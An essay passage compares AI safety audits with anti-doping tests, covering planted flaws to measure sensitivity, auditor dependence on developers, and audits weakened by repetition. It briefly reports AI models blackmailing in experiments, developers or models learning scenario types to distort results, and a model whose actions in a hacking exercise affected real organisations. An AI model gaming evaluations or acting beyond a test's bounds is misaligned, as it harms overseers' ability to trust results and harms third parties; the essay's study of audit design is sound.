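An auditor can copy an AI model freely, unlike a urine sample, so it can train some copies to misbehave and see how many the test catches. This would be similar to the blind trials that Donald Berry wanted from doping laboratories. Deliberate flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the measured sensitivity could be too high.

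Copying also helps the developer, which can test its own model on millions of imitation questions before the auditor arrives. By contrast, an athlete who wants to rehearse a drug test needs a cooperative laboratory, as Russia's athletes had in Moscow.

A doping officer watches the athlete give her sample, but an auditor doesn't see the developer prepare the AI model. So a frontier audit depends more on access to the company than a drug test does on access to the athlete's home.

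Anti-doping laboratories can estimate how much natural readings vary because they analyse hundreds of thousands of samples a year, whereas AI auditors test very few parties. METR lists five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, and says they have also given it access to their models and free use of them for its research. An auditor that depends on so few companies would take a risk by offending one. Four companies took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and each could withdraw without any announcement, so readers can't treat the participants as a fair sample of the industry.

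Unlike an athlete's urine test, an AI safety audit can become less reliable when it is repeated, because the developer learns something each time, even if it sees only a score and a few examples. Anthropic's blackmail experiments suggest that knowing the type of scenario is enough to distort the results, so an auditor has to replace the types of scenario as well as the wording.

The biggest difference is that a late discovery can put less right in AI than in sport. Sports officials can give a medal to someone else years later, but nobody can undo an attack that a released model has helped to carry out, or recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Some harm can also happen during the test. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's hacking exercise.

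An AI auditor therefore can't rely on retesting as much as the Olympic authorities do. In the imagined audit, the model was in public use for six months before anyone found the flaw. A stricter pass mark might not have caught it, because the auditor didn't yet know the method. Releasing the model first to a small group of users, with monitoring, would have limited the damage and might have revealed the method sooner.
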